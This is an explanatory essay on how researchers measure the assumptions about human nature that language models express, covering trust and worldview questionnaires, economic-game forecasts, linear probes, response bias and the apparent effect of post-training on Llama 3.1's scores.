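# Measuring the Implicit Theories of Human Nature Held by Language Models

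## What it means for a language model to hold a theory of human nature

An implicit theory of human nature is an assumption about what people are like that shapes someone's judgement, usually without their stating it. Psychologists have measured such assumptions in people for decades. Researchers now also look for them in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users ask these systems many questions whose answers depend on what somebody else is like or will do next.

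Suppose a user asks whether to give a second chance to a friend who cheated him out of some money and has since apologised. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses a similar case, imagining two models that are equally helpful and harmless but differ in one belief, whether human nature is good or selfish. One model may advise forgiveness and the other caution. Neither reply need contain a factual error or anything dangerous, so both would pass the usual checks, and the user cannot tell from the reply that an assumption about people in general decided the advice.

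### Three questions about people

Dweck, Chiu and Hong (1995), in *Implicit Theories and Their Role in Judgments and Reactions*, drew on George Kelly's earlier idea that ordinary people interpret one another with something like the unstated premises of a scientific model. They focused on one premise, about whether a human quality such as intelligence or moral character can change. An entity theory, or fixed mindset, is the belief that it cannot change much, and an incremental theory, or growth mindset, is the belief that people can develop it. In their example, a man steals bread from a bakery. Someone with an entity theory of character tends to conclude that the man is dishonest, while someone with an incremental theory looks for a need or an intention behind the act and may conclude that he was desperate. Entity theorists also lean towards punishing a wrongdoer, and incremental theorists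 towards reforming him. Levy, Plaks and colleagues (2001), in *Static Versus Dynamic Theories and the Perception of Groups*, note that people may be unaware both of their theories and of how those theories affect their understanding of others.

Besides whether people can change, it matters for the cheated friend whether people are mostly cooperative or mostly selfish, and whether they choose rationally, meaning that they pick the option that best serves their aims given what they know. The survey that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave to models has a multiple-choice item close to each of these three questions: how far human nature can change, which moral inclinations are innate, and whether behaviour usually comes from deliberate reasoning or unconscious drives. The last item corresponds only roughly to rational choice, since a person can pick the best option out of habit, without deliberating.

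These questions are logically independent. Someone can believe that character is fixed without thinking badly of people, and Levy and colleagues report that entity theorists endorsed both positive and negative stereotypes of ethnic groups more strongly. A rational chooser can be generous if the welfare of others is among his aims. Different combinations of these beliefs lead to different advice, and a single score for optimism about humanity would obscure those differences. If people are selfish but rational, the user should lend to the friend again only on terms that make cheating unprofitable. If most people are decent but character is fixed, the friend is an unlucky exception, and the user should drop him and go on trusting everyone else. If character can change, the user should look at what the friend has done since the apology.

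### What "belief" means here

Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that a model believes a proposition to the extent that treating it as believing that proposition helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Saying that a model assumes people are selfish, in this functional sense, makes no claim about whether the model is conscious or believes anything in the way a person does. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the word "quasi-belief" for much the same purpose. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to give psychological tests to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat traits and values similarly, as systematic patterns in a model's responses and not evidence of an underlying psychological state.

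Some philosophers require more than this for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but points out that many representations are not beliefs. A person who imagines a burglar on the stairs represents a burglar without believing in one. On this view, beliefs are distinguished by the standard of correctness that governs them, and a state can carry information without being subject to that standard. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare language model, which is completely passive, but finds the word more appropriate when the model is part of a chatbot that does things.

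Researchers can take these measurements without settling that dispute, but a model can still fail to meet the functional definition. For example, a model might agree on a questionnaire that moral character never changes, then recommend rehabilitation for every offender a user describes. Treating it as an entity theorist would help predict its next questionnaire answer but little else. Under the functional definition, this model has at most a very narrow belief that affects only its questionnaire answers. Whether the assumptions found in models are broader than that is an empirical question, and it is central to most of the research.

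### Why one model can hold several theories at once

In the strict sense, as Shanahan explains, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next, written P(next token | text so far). Developers first train this function on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model.

Predicting text well requires some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, a base model has to predict what David would do. The model used in the paper had him put his own ambitions first and write a lukewarm reference. That continuation reflects a small theory of human nature, but the theory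 belongs to the story as much as to the model, because a good predictor would also have to be able to write the different ending that a devotional tract about David would call for.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on dialogues and on feedback about its replies, so that it follows instructions and answers in ways they approve of. Marks and colleagues propose that this stage selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. If they are right, an assistant's view of people is a trait of that character, and one might expect it to be fairly coherent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), however, raises the concern that post-training produces a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, with values inherited from whatever the fragments contained. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*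 (2026) adds evidence of such inheritance. It found that internal patterns for character traits that appeared early in the base model's training could still alter the finished assistant's behaviour. One model could therefore express a cynical forum poster's outlook on some topics and a patient school counsellor's on others.

The assumptions a model expresses can also vary with context. A system prompt is an instruction that a company or researcher places ahead of the conversation, often out of the user's sight. It can be as short as "You are a tax accountant", one of the sentences that Lopez-Sola and colleagues used. It can change which assumptions the model expresses without changing the model's parameters (the numbers set by training). Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a particular conversation instead of to the model in the abstract. On his account, two chats that give opposite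 views of humanity would involve two quasi-believers, and neither would be contradicting itself.

People can also be inconsistent in this way. Dweck and colleagues found that some people hold one sweeping theory, while others think intelligence is fixed and moral character is not, or the reverse. Levy and colleagues describe experiments that led people to believe, for the length of a study, either that traits are fixed or that they can change. A model can therefore be inconsistent and still hold assumptions, but a researcher who has measured an assumption in one setting cannot take it for granted in another.

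### Four kinds of measurement

The most direct method is to ask a model how far it agrees with a general statement about people. One item from Dweck and colleagues reads "There is not much that can be done to change a person's moral traits", with six answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The model's answer is a self-report. *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted an established scale of attitudes to human nature to collect self-reports from models. Self-reports are easy to collect, and where human scores exist they allow a comparison with people. But they can't be scored against correct answers, and Dweck and colleagues say explicitly that neither of their two theories is the correct one. Self-reports are also open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good, and post-training rewards models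 for answers that people approve of.

A language model's predictions about what people will do can be checked against what people actually do. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2023) gave chatbots the instructions of the dictator game, an experiment in which one participant receives money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. It told the chatbot to imagine 1,000 people in a given country making this decision, and asked, "How would you estimate the distribution of their choices?" Real participants had already played these games, so the forecasts could be compared with their choices. The main worry is that the published results may have been in a model's training data and the model may be repeating them, in which case a good forecast reveals little about its general picture of people.

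Capraro and colleagues also explain why forecasts matter outside the laboratory. A model that overestimates selfishness may discourage cooperation, since many people cooperate only when they expect others to do so. A model that overestimates altruism may lead a charity to plan for more donations than it receives.

A model can also explain or judge one particular person. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In some versions, Dr Bauer reports the colleague. The model then rates, from 1 to 6, statements about why Dr Bauer acted as he did, including that he meant to harm the colleague. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) covers related judgements, such as how large a loan to give someone or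 how many hours to leave a child in that person's care. Such items reveal a model's assumptions because the descriptions leave gaps that the model has to fill. But Dr Bauer is fictional and has no real motives, so the model's ratings can only be compared with those of human readers. A model that finds less malice in him than readers do is not necessarily wrong, since the readers may be too suspicious.

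The last kind of measurement is advice, such as whether the user should give the cheating friend a second chance. It is the closest of the four to what people do with chatbots, and the hardest to interpret. A cautious answer might come from a low opinion of people, but it might equally come from post-training that favours caution whenever a user could lose money, or from a hint in the message that the user has already decided. To separate these causes, a researcher has to vary what the request implies about people and keep the rest of it the same.

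### Looking inside the model

All four measurements use only the model's output, which can differ from what the model has computed internally. While a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what it has computed so far. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates one property from a weighted sum of these numbers. Wu and Shi trained their probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They then applied the probes to the model's activations on Dr Bauer's story, taken just before it gave its rating, and put the probe readings and the rating on the same scale. A large gap between the two would suggest that the rating understates or overstates how strongly the model represents a motive internally.

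A probe may mislead by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest, such as an unpleasant tone instead of malice. It may also decode information that the model never uses. Researchers can check for this second problem by steering, which means adding a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) to the model's activations and seeing whether the output changes. *Persona vectors*, a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes directions that control a model's character traits. If adding more of the "malice" direction raises the model's malice ratings, that direction can influence those ratings. The model may not rely on it in ordinary use, however, because steering can force activations into states that no normal prompt would produce. Both techniques require access to a model's internals, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

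### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too many is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Dweck and colleagues tested their questionnaires for reliability and validity. When the same people answered twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at about 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. As evidence of validity, the scores were unrelated to scholastic test results and to a standard measure of the wish to look good, and people who rejected the statements about fixed qualities gave clearly incremental reasons when researchers asked them to explain. The questionnaires contain no statements in favour of change, a design choice that bears directly on language models. In earlier studies, such statements were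 so attractive that even people who had agreed that a quality is fixed went on to agree that it can develop, so the statements did not separate people who held different views.

Researchers can test whether a scale gives reliable results with a model by repeating the questions, rewording the items and shuffling the answer options. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did all three. Consistent answers are necessary but prove little by themselves, since training may have taught the model a stock reply. Researchers also can't assume that a scale validated on people is valid for models, because a trait may not mean the same thing in a model as it does in a person. Ye and colleagues call this problem construct equivalence. For example, the evidence that entity theorists punish more readily comes from studies of people. To establish the same link in a model, researchers have to show that agreement with "character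 cannot change" goes together with forecasts that offenders will offend again, explanations that appeal to fixed traits, and advice to refuse the friend a second chance.

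## A scale of trust in human nature given to language models

Ni and colleagues adapted the Philosophies of Human Nature Scale for language models. The psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman published the scale in 1964, three decades before the paper by Dweck and colleagues, to measure what a person expects of people in general. *Philosophy of Human Nature*, a reference entry from the University of British Columbia's Sauder business school, quotes his definition of such views as expectancies "that people will behave in certain ways". These expectancies are close to an implicit theory, so the scale is a natural choice for finding out what a model assumes about people.

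In April 2025 Ni and colleagues reported that language models given their version of the scale showed a "systemic lack of trust in humans", and that more intelligent models showed less trust. If both findings are right, and if the models' answers carry over into their advice, chatbots may be steering users away from cooperation, and the problem will grow as developers build more capable models.

### Wrightsman's scale

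The scale has 84 statements, 14 for each of six dimensions. Respondents mark each statement from +3 (agree strongly) to −3 (disagree strongly). There is no zero, so even an undecided respondent has to agree or disagree.

Two of the statements about trustworthiness are "Most people are basically honest" and "Most people would tell a lie if they could gain by it." Agreeing with the first raises the score and agreeing with the second lowers it, so someone who agrees somewhat with the first (+2) and slightly with the second (+1) gets 2 − 1 = +1 from the pair. Each dimension has seven statements of each kind, and its total can range from −42 to +42.

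For his master's thesis, *Philosophy of Human Nature as a Function of Political Preference, Political Involvement*, Anderson (1969) gave the full scale to 120 students and party members in Washington State. The table shows averages calculated from his figures.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average of Anderson's 120 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | People are honest, moral and reliable | +4.8 |
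| Altruism | People are unselfish and care about others | −0.8 |
| Independence | People keep to their convictions under pressure to conform | −2.3 |
| Strength of will and rationality | People understand their own motives and control what happens to them | +7.7 |
| Complexity | People are hard to understand | +9.0 |
| Variability | People differ from one another and can change | +12.1 |

Wrightsman's scoring adds the first four dimensions together to measure the favourableness of a person's view of human nature, which ranges from −168 to +168. It leaves complexity and variability out of that total because someone can find people hard to understand without thinking badly of them. A low score on one of the four dimensions does not always mean distrust, since a person who thinks that most people follow the crowd may still trust them to repay a loan.

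Variability is a poor measure of the belief that people can change. Most of its 14 statements concern differences between people, or between one person's behaviour in different situations. Only two concern whether someone changes over the years, so a high score does not show that a respondent has an incremental theory of character.

### The version for language models

Ni and colleagues' adaptation, the Machine-based Philosophies of Human Nature Scale (M-PHNS), keeps the six dimensions. Some of Wrightsman's statements would be odd to put to a chatbot. Several statements about complexity concern whether the respondent's first impressions of people turn out to be right, and a chatbot has not met anyone in the sense intended. Another statement, about whether most people would share a fallout shelter with their neighbours during a nuclear attack, was more topical in 1964.

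Ni and colleagues justify their choice of scale by its decades of validation, but that validation was all done with people, and even with people the results are uneven. Anderson predicted that Democrats would score higher than Republicans on trustworthiness and altruism and lower on independence and strength of will, but found no significant difference between the parties on any dimension. He could not tell whether the parties held the same view of people or the scale was too insensitive to detect a difference.

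Social desirability bias should push a model towards kind answers about humanity, so the finding of low trust is harder to dismiss as politeness than a finding of high trust would be.

### What counts as a lack of trust

A negative total means that a respondent leans towards the unfavourable statements, but zero is not a natural dividing line between trust and distrust, because the total depends on how strongly the statements are worded. "Most people are basically honest" is easier to accept than a statement that most people would return a lost wallet full of cash, so a scale with more statements of the second kind would make everyone look more cynical.

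A model's score is more meaningful when compared with people's scores, and Anderson's respondents in Kittitas County also scored close to zero. A model with an altruism score of −1 would be about as trusting as they were, so it would be misleading to say it had a systemic lack of trust unless the same description applied to them.

How trusting a model looks also depends on which people it is compared with. In Anderson's sample, the adults averaged about +8.7 on trustworthiness and +4.0 on altruism, while the students averaged about +0.9 and −5.6. Individual trustworthiness scores ranged from −22 to +36. A model that scored zero on both dimensions would look distrustful compared with the adults, but compared with the students it would look ordinary on trustworthiness and rather generous in its view of human altruism. These 1969 figures can't simply serve as norms for the M-PHNS, because the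 people answered Wrightsman's original wording more than half a century ago. A fair test would give the machine version, word for word, to a present-day sample of people and report how far each model falls from their average relative to the spread of their scores.

A model could also score lower than people do and still be right. Whether most people would lie for gain is partly a factual question, although the statement does not specify the size of the gain or who would be hurt. If people flatter their own species on questionnaires, a model that matched them would share the error. Ni and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind can diagnose cognitive biases in models, but a low score is evidence of bias only if people are more trustworthy than the score implies.

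*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used a different method, the trust game, and got a different result for at least one model. In this game, one player can send money to another, the sum grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to give back. Sending money makes sense only if the sender expects a fair return. The study fed each model's answers back to it over repeated rounds, a technique meant to bring out what the model expects before it has any evidence about the other player. The expectations of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 closely tracked those of human participants. This does not refute Ni and colleagues, since the game concerns one exchange over money and their scale covers human nature at large. But GPT-4.1 did not expect less from a stranger in the game than people do, as a model that distrusted people across the board ought to.

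### The link with capability

In a correlation across models, each model is a single data point, no matter how many times researchers question it, so the number of models limits what the correlation can show. With five models, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With ten models the threshold is about −0.63, and with thirty it is about −0.36. These thresholds also assume that the models are independent, which they rarely are. If ten models come from three developers, models from the same developer share training data and methods, and one developer's post-training choices could produce much of the trend.

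More capable models also tend to be larger and newer, and to have had more post-training. Researchers could separate these factors by comparing a base model with its assistant version, or models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. If the trend has continued, the far more capable models released since April 2025 should score lower for trust in people than any that Ni and colleagues could have tested.

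There is a further difficulty, which comes from the way models fill in questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They wanted to separate a respondent's trait from response bias, the habit of favouring one end of the answer scale whatever the statement says. On a scale centred on zero, their model of an answer is

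answer = (direction of the item × trait) + bias + noise,

where the direction is +1 for a statement that expresses the trait and −1 for a statement that expresses its opposite. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent with a strong bias towards agreement will agree with both.

As the questionnaire's designers intended, people who agreed more with one set of statements tended to agree less with the opposite set, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five personality traits. Among the language models, the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with one set of statements also tended to agree with their opposites. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five of the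 models gave the same number for every item.

Meyer and colleagues did not test Wrightsman's scale, but their formula can be used to calculate how a model that marks +2 for all 84 statements would score on it. For trustworthiness, the model would gain 14 points from the seven favourable statements and lose 14 on the seven unfavourable ones, for a total of zero. A model that weighed each statement and came out evenly divided would get the same total. Wrightsman's balanced design therefore prevents habitual agreement from being scored as trust, but the resulting score can still be mistaken for neutrality.

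This affects the claimed correlation because response bias was somewhat weaker in more capable models. The ten commercial models that Meyer and colleagues tested were less biased than the 46 open ones, although the decline with size among the open models was not statistically significant. If weak models' answers don't depend on the content of the statements and average out near zero, while strong models' answers do depend on it and are moderately cynical, trust would appear to fall with capability even though the weak models never expressed any trust.

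An adaptation with unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements would be more vulnerable to this bias. If a dimension had ten favourable statements and four unfavourable ones, a model that answered +1 to everything would score +6 and look mildly trusting, while a better model with no such habit and no view either way would score about zero. The bias ran in both directions across the 56 models, so it would not always make trust appear to fall as models improve, but in a small sample the weaker models could easily be the ones that tend to agree. Researchers can check for this by reporting each model's average answers to the favourable and unfavourable statements separately. A model that distrusts people should reject the favourable statements and accept the unfavourable ones.

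*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) offers less discouraging evidence. It gave models psychological questionnaires repeatedly and in several languages, and found that the profiles contained stable information about which model had produced them. The profiles also shifted with language, and models were harder to recognise across languages than within one. A low trust score may therefore reflect a repeatable pattern in how a model answers in, say, English, though a fixed habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could also produce repeatable scores.

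The trend could also be real and reflect greater knowledge of how people behave. In Anderson's sample, people active in party politics averaged about 0 on favourableness, compared with about +18 for inactive people, and the active group also rated human nature as more complex. Anderson speculated that people who join political parties lose some of their good opinion of others and gain some insight into them. A capable model may similarly have learned more about fraud, broken promises and the gap between what people profess and what they do. If so, training it to score higher could make it less accurate.

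### Mental loop learning

Ni and colleagues tried to make models score higher. Their method, mental loop learning, lets a model keep adjusting what they call its value system through simulated experience. The procedure constructs a moral scenario, and the model works through it in a virtual interaction. The model then revises its values and carries them into the next scenario. A scenario might feature a customer who notices that a shopkeeper has undercharged her. If the model predicts that she will keep quiet and she owns up, it has a reason to rate people slightly more favorably.

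Mental loop learning raised trust in humans significantly more than two simpler methods did. One was a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a character, such as someone with great faith in humanity. The other was an instruction prompt, which tells the model directly how to behave. Anyone can get a more trusting answer from a chatbot by asking for one, so a more elaborate method should at least do better than these prompts.

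But the honest customer is fictional and owns up because the simulation has her do so. Even a thousand such customers would provide no new evidence about real ones. At best, working through particular situations draws out knowledge that the model gained in training but fails to use when responding to a sweeping statement about "most people". The model may instead be learning which answers its trainers want. Scenarios in which people behave badly would help distinguish these explanations. If trust also rises after those, the method is pushing the model towards a fixed answer, largely regardless of what the scenarios contain.

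A higher score also means little if nothing else changes. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used persona prompts to make models describe themselves as more agreeable. They then tested whether the models also gave way more often, as studies of people suggest agreeable respondents should. Each model gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the question again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. The persona prompts had a large effect on the agreeableness score (a coefficient of 3.95) but almost none on switching (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

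Mental loop learning might do better, since it outperformed persona prompts on the trust scale itself. Researchers could check by testing a model before and after the procedure on tasks that do not resemble a questionnaire, such as predicting how much money strangers will share or deciding whether to forgive a repentant friend who cheated. They should also include cases that call for suspicion, such as a caller who claims to be from the user's bank and wants a password. A model that has learned something about people should become more willing to forgive the friend and stay just as wary of the caller.

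## Two worldview questionnaires given to eight models

In November 2026 Lopez-Sola and colleagues reported that language models also take a bleaker view of the world than people do. They gave eight models two questionnaires. The Primals Inventory has 18 statements about the world as a whole and comes with scores from 5,171 adults, so the models can be compared directly with people. The other, a 42-question survey, covers many more topics, including whether people are innately good and whether human nature can change, but it has no human scores. Unlike Wrightsman's scale, the Primals Inventory is not specifically about people, so its results bear on human nature only to the extent that a model's view of the world reflects its view of people.

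### The Primals Inventory

A primal world belief is a very general belief about the world, such as that it is safe or dangerous, beautiful or ugly. Clifton, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Primal World Beliefs*, looked for such beliefs in sacred texts, novels, films, speeches and about 80,000 tweets that began with phrases like "The world is". They then tested 234 statements on American adults and arrived at 26 beliefs and a 99-item questionnaire. They expect these beliefs to shape how people interpret ambiguous situations, mostly without their noticing, much as an implicit theory of character does.

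*Brief Measures of the Four Highest-Order Primal World Beliefs*, by Clifton and Yaden, introduces a short form that measures only the four broadest beliefs. Respondents choose one of six answers to each item, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (5), and the score on each scale is the average of its items. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

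| Scale | What a high score means | One of its items | Human average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is good overall | "Most things in the world are good" | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Safe | The world is safe and cooperative | "I tend to see the world as pretty safe" | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| Enticing | The world is abundant and fascinating | "Most things in life are kind of boring" (reversed) | 3.83 | 0.77 |
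| Alive | Events have a purpose | "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose" | 3.01 | 1.15 |

Some items run in the opposite direction from their scale, and *Primals Inventories Administration Instructions* (Clifton, 2021) reverses them by subtracting the answer from 5. Suppose someone slightly agrees that the world is pretty safe (3), agrees that most things in it are good (4) and disagrees that most things are "harmless and totally safe" (1). They also slightly agree that the world is dangerous (3, which becomes 2), disagree that it is cut-throat (1, which becomes 4) and slightly disagree that most things have a habit of getting worse (2, which becomes 3). The six values add up to 17, and dividing by six gives a Safe score of 2.83, almost exactly the human average.

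### The survey built on Koltko-Rivera's dimensions

In 2004 the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera reviewed research on worldviews and sorted the beliefs he found into groups such as human nature, will, truth and relations between people. Lopez-Sola and colleagues turned his scheme into 42 multiple-choice questions. They call the 119 possible answers "positions".

Two of the questions bear directly on implicit theories of human nature. The question on moral orientation offers the options "good", meaning an innate inclination towards empathy, cooperation and care, and "evil", meaning one towards selfishness, aggression and disregard for others. The question on mutability offers "changeable", meaning capable of deep transformation, and "permanent", meaning essentially fixed once formed. These last two options resemble incremental and entity theories, but they concern human nature in general. Someone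 could consistently think that the species never changes but that a particular thief can reform.

The format of the questions limits what the answers can reveal. A model may select both "good" and "evil", as most thoughtful people presumably would, but that answer is the same whether the model treats nine people in ten as decent or nine in ten as bad. The mutability question allows only one option, even if the model's view is that people change somewhat, slowly and with effort. According to Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of "The Psychology of Worldviews"*, Koltko-Rivera noted that many of the options in his scheme do not exclude one another.

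### How the models answered

The eight models came from six developers and included two of the most capable models of 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other six were GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.3, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model completed both questionnaires ten times with no system prompt, giving 600 answers per model. Each request contained one question and none of the model's earlier answers. The models therefore could not check their answers against one another, as people can when they take the Primals Inventory, because they usually see all 18 statements on one page.

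Their answers were still stable. On the Primals Inventory, scores varied less between runs of the same model than between models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also reworded all 18 statements, in case the models had memorised the published ones. The 32 scores (four scales for each of eight models) correlated at 0.99 across the two wordings and differed by 0.15 points on average. Answers to the 42-question survey were less stable. Two runs of the same model differed on 13 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, differing between runs on 5 per cent of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least, differing on 21 per cent.

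### Scores against the human norms

On average the models scored below people on all four scales of the Primals Inventory. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing, and the models differed from one another less than people do.

Indifference alone does not explain the models' low scores. A respondent with no opinions, whose answers averaged the midpoint of 2.5, would also score below the human average on all four scales, because people lean towards the positive end of each. But that respondent would fall furthest below people on Enticing, by 1.33 points, whereas the models came closest to people on that scale. Enticing was also the highest of the four scores for every model.

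Alive is the hardest scale to interpret. Two of its five items are "The universe needs me for something important" and a statement that events often feel as if they are happening to help the respondent. Both items also count towards Good. A chatbot that has learned not to claim feelings or a destiny will probably reject them, whatever it assumes about the rest of the world. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that safety training reduced three small models' belief in God and their attribution of minds to animals and natural objects, but did not significantly change their attribution of minds to people. A low Alive score may therefore be poor evidence of a model's view of human nature.

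Claude Opus 5 stood out by scoring close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it on Enticing. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores for Good and Safe, Grok 4.3 for Enticing and DeepSeek V4 Flash for Alive. If Safe measures anything like trust, these results weigh against the claim by Ni and colleagues that more intelligent models trust people less, because Claude Opus 5 is one of the two most capable models and GPT-4.1 nano is a small, older one. However, two models are too few to show a trend, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in either direction.

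The human averages are also limited because they come from 5,171 adults who chose to take part, most of them English speakers living in the United States. The models' training text comes from all over the world, so differences between the models and this group may partly reflect how American volunteers differ from other people. Better comparisons should be possible as researchers begin to measure primal beliefs elsewhere, as in *Predictors of young adults primal world beliefs in eight countries* (2025).

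### A dangerous world and bad people

Safe is the scale most relevant to human nature, but only one of its six items, about the world being cut-throat instead of cooperative, clearly refers to how people or other creatures treat one another. Someone might agree that the world is dangerous because of earthquakes and cancer, yet have a high opinion of other people. The scale is meant to capture a broader outlook, and *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025) describes low scorers as seeing a "Hobbesian world" of misery, scarcity and brutality.

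Among people, seeing the world as safe and trusting others are moderately related. In a sample of 524 Americans, Clifton and colleagues found an association of 0.52 between Safe and trust in other people, after adjusting for age, sex, education and income. By the usual interpretation, differences in Safe account for about a quarter of the differences in trust. The link with people's own conduct was weaker than expected. Those who saw the world as cooperative were only slightly less Machiavellian, or inclined to manipulate others (a correlation of −0.11).

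An experiment in *Social Priors* (2026) suggests that models show a connection similar to the one found in people. The researchers trained models on documents that described the users of AI systems as either prosocial or antisocial, then gave them the full 99-item questionnaire. Prosocial documents raised the scores for Good and Safe, and antisocial documents lowered them. OLMo 3.1, an open model, scored 2.5 on Safe after prosocial training and 1.4 after antisocial training, a gap larger than the standard deviation among people. Assumptions about people can therefore affect how safe a model rates the world. A low Safe score is weaker evidence that a model has negative assumptions about people, because the score could have other causes, such as training data full of warnings about chemicals and malware.

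### Answers about human nature

The 42-question survey gives more direct evidence. On every run, all eight models attributed behaviour to both conscious reasoning and unconscious or irrational drives, named both biology and environment as major influences, and answered that human behaviour needs complex explanations. They described all human groups as equal in worth and people as ideally interdependent, and chose cooperation over competition or keeping to oneself as the most natural and effective way to interact. They were also unanimous that political and economic systems distribute power and resources unfairly and that life is worthwhile.

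Models that rate the world as less safe than people do can still choose cooperation every time, so their Primals Inventory scores alone don't show that they think people are selfish. However, the cooperation question is a weak test because it combines what is natural with what is effective. A model that expects people to behave badly could still recommend cooperation. Cooperation is also the nicest-sounding answer, so social desirability bias may have contributed to the agreement.

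The evidence is thinner on the two central questions, moral orientation and mutability. Lopez-Sola and colleagues mention neither when describing the answers the models shared, and neither is among the five points on which the models differed most. Those five were whether morality has a transcendent source, whether the group comes before the individual, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, whether mechanistic explanations are the most illuminating, and whether prayer or magic can change the world. There is some evidence on moral orientation from a prompt with a Buddhist flavour. It reduced the share of answers that included an innate inclination to evil, which was one of the prompt's five largest effects, so at least some models must have been selecting "evil" without the prompt. They may well have selected "good" too, in which case their starting view was the ordinary one that people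 are capable of both.

The survey has no human norms, so it can't show whether the models are more cynical or more generous about people than people are. The main agreement figure, 53 unanimous positions out of 119 (45 per cent), includes positions that no model ever chose. When every model says that humanity should live in harmony with nature, for example, that one shared opinion counts as three unanimous positions, because all the models have also rejected submitting to nature and mastering it. Models can easily agree in rejecting some options, such as divination as a reliable source of knowledge.

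Researchers could also use the survey to check whether the link Dweck and colleagues found between an entity theory and punishment holds in models. One question offers a choice between rehabilitation and retribution as the main purpose of responding to serious wrongdoing. If the link holds, models that call human nature permanent should choose retribution more often. Eight models are too few to test this, but researchers could put the same questions to several dozen.

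### One model before and after post-training

To find out where the bleak scores come from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and to the assistant Meta made from it. Meta fine-tuned the assistant on example dialogues and on the model's own highest-rated replies, then trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and slightly below it on Enticing. The assistant scored significantly lower than the base model on the first three scales, below the human range and close to the average of the other eight models. The two versions did not differ on Enticing.

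The authors suggest that training against harm may be responsible. A model that learns to look for danger in many kinds of requests might come to treat the world as more dangerous. Two other experiments make this plausible. In *Social Priors*, learning that users were antisocial was enough to lower a model's scores. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a belief from examples of how someone who holds it would react. Refusals are reactions too, so training a model on thousands of wary ones might teach it to distrust people.

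But a single pair of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) cannot establish this, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge. The two versions differ by all of Meta's post-training, including the training for helpfulness, the change of tone and the habit of giving balanced answers, and any of these might have lowered the scores. The effect might also be peculiar to Llama. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on how far they let personal preferences override cultural norms, and found that post-training moved Llama furthest towards personal preferences but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms. The abstract of the worldview study nevertheless states its finding as a general one, that "base models have a more positive outlook".

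There is also some doubt about whether the base model had a humanlike outlook to begin with. Base models are not trained to fill in questionnaires, and this one received each statement as a fragment of a transcript between a user and an assistant. Its answers varied so much that the researchers ran the questionnaire twenty times instead of ten. Under the scoring rules, a respondent who ignored the statements and answered "agree" to every one would get the following scores, shown beside the human range of one standard deviation either side of the average.

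| Scale | Score for answering "agree" to everything | Human range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.80 | 2.62 to 4.08 | Within |
| Safe | 2.50 | 1.97 to 3.79 | Within |
| Enticing | 2.71 | 3.06 to 4.60 | Below |
| Alive | 3.40 | 1.86 to 4.16 | Within |

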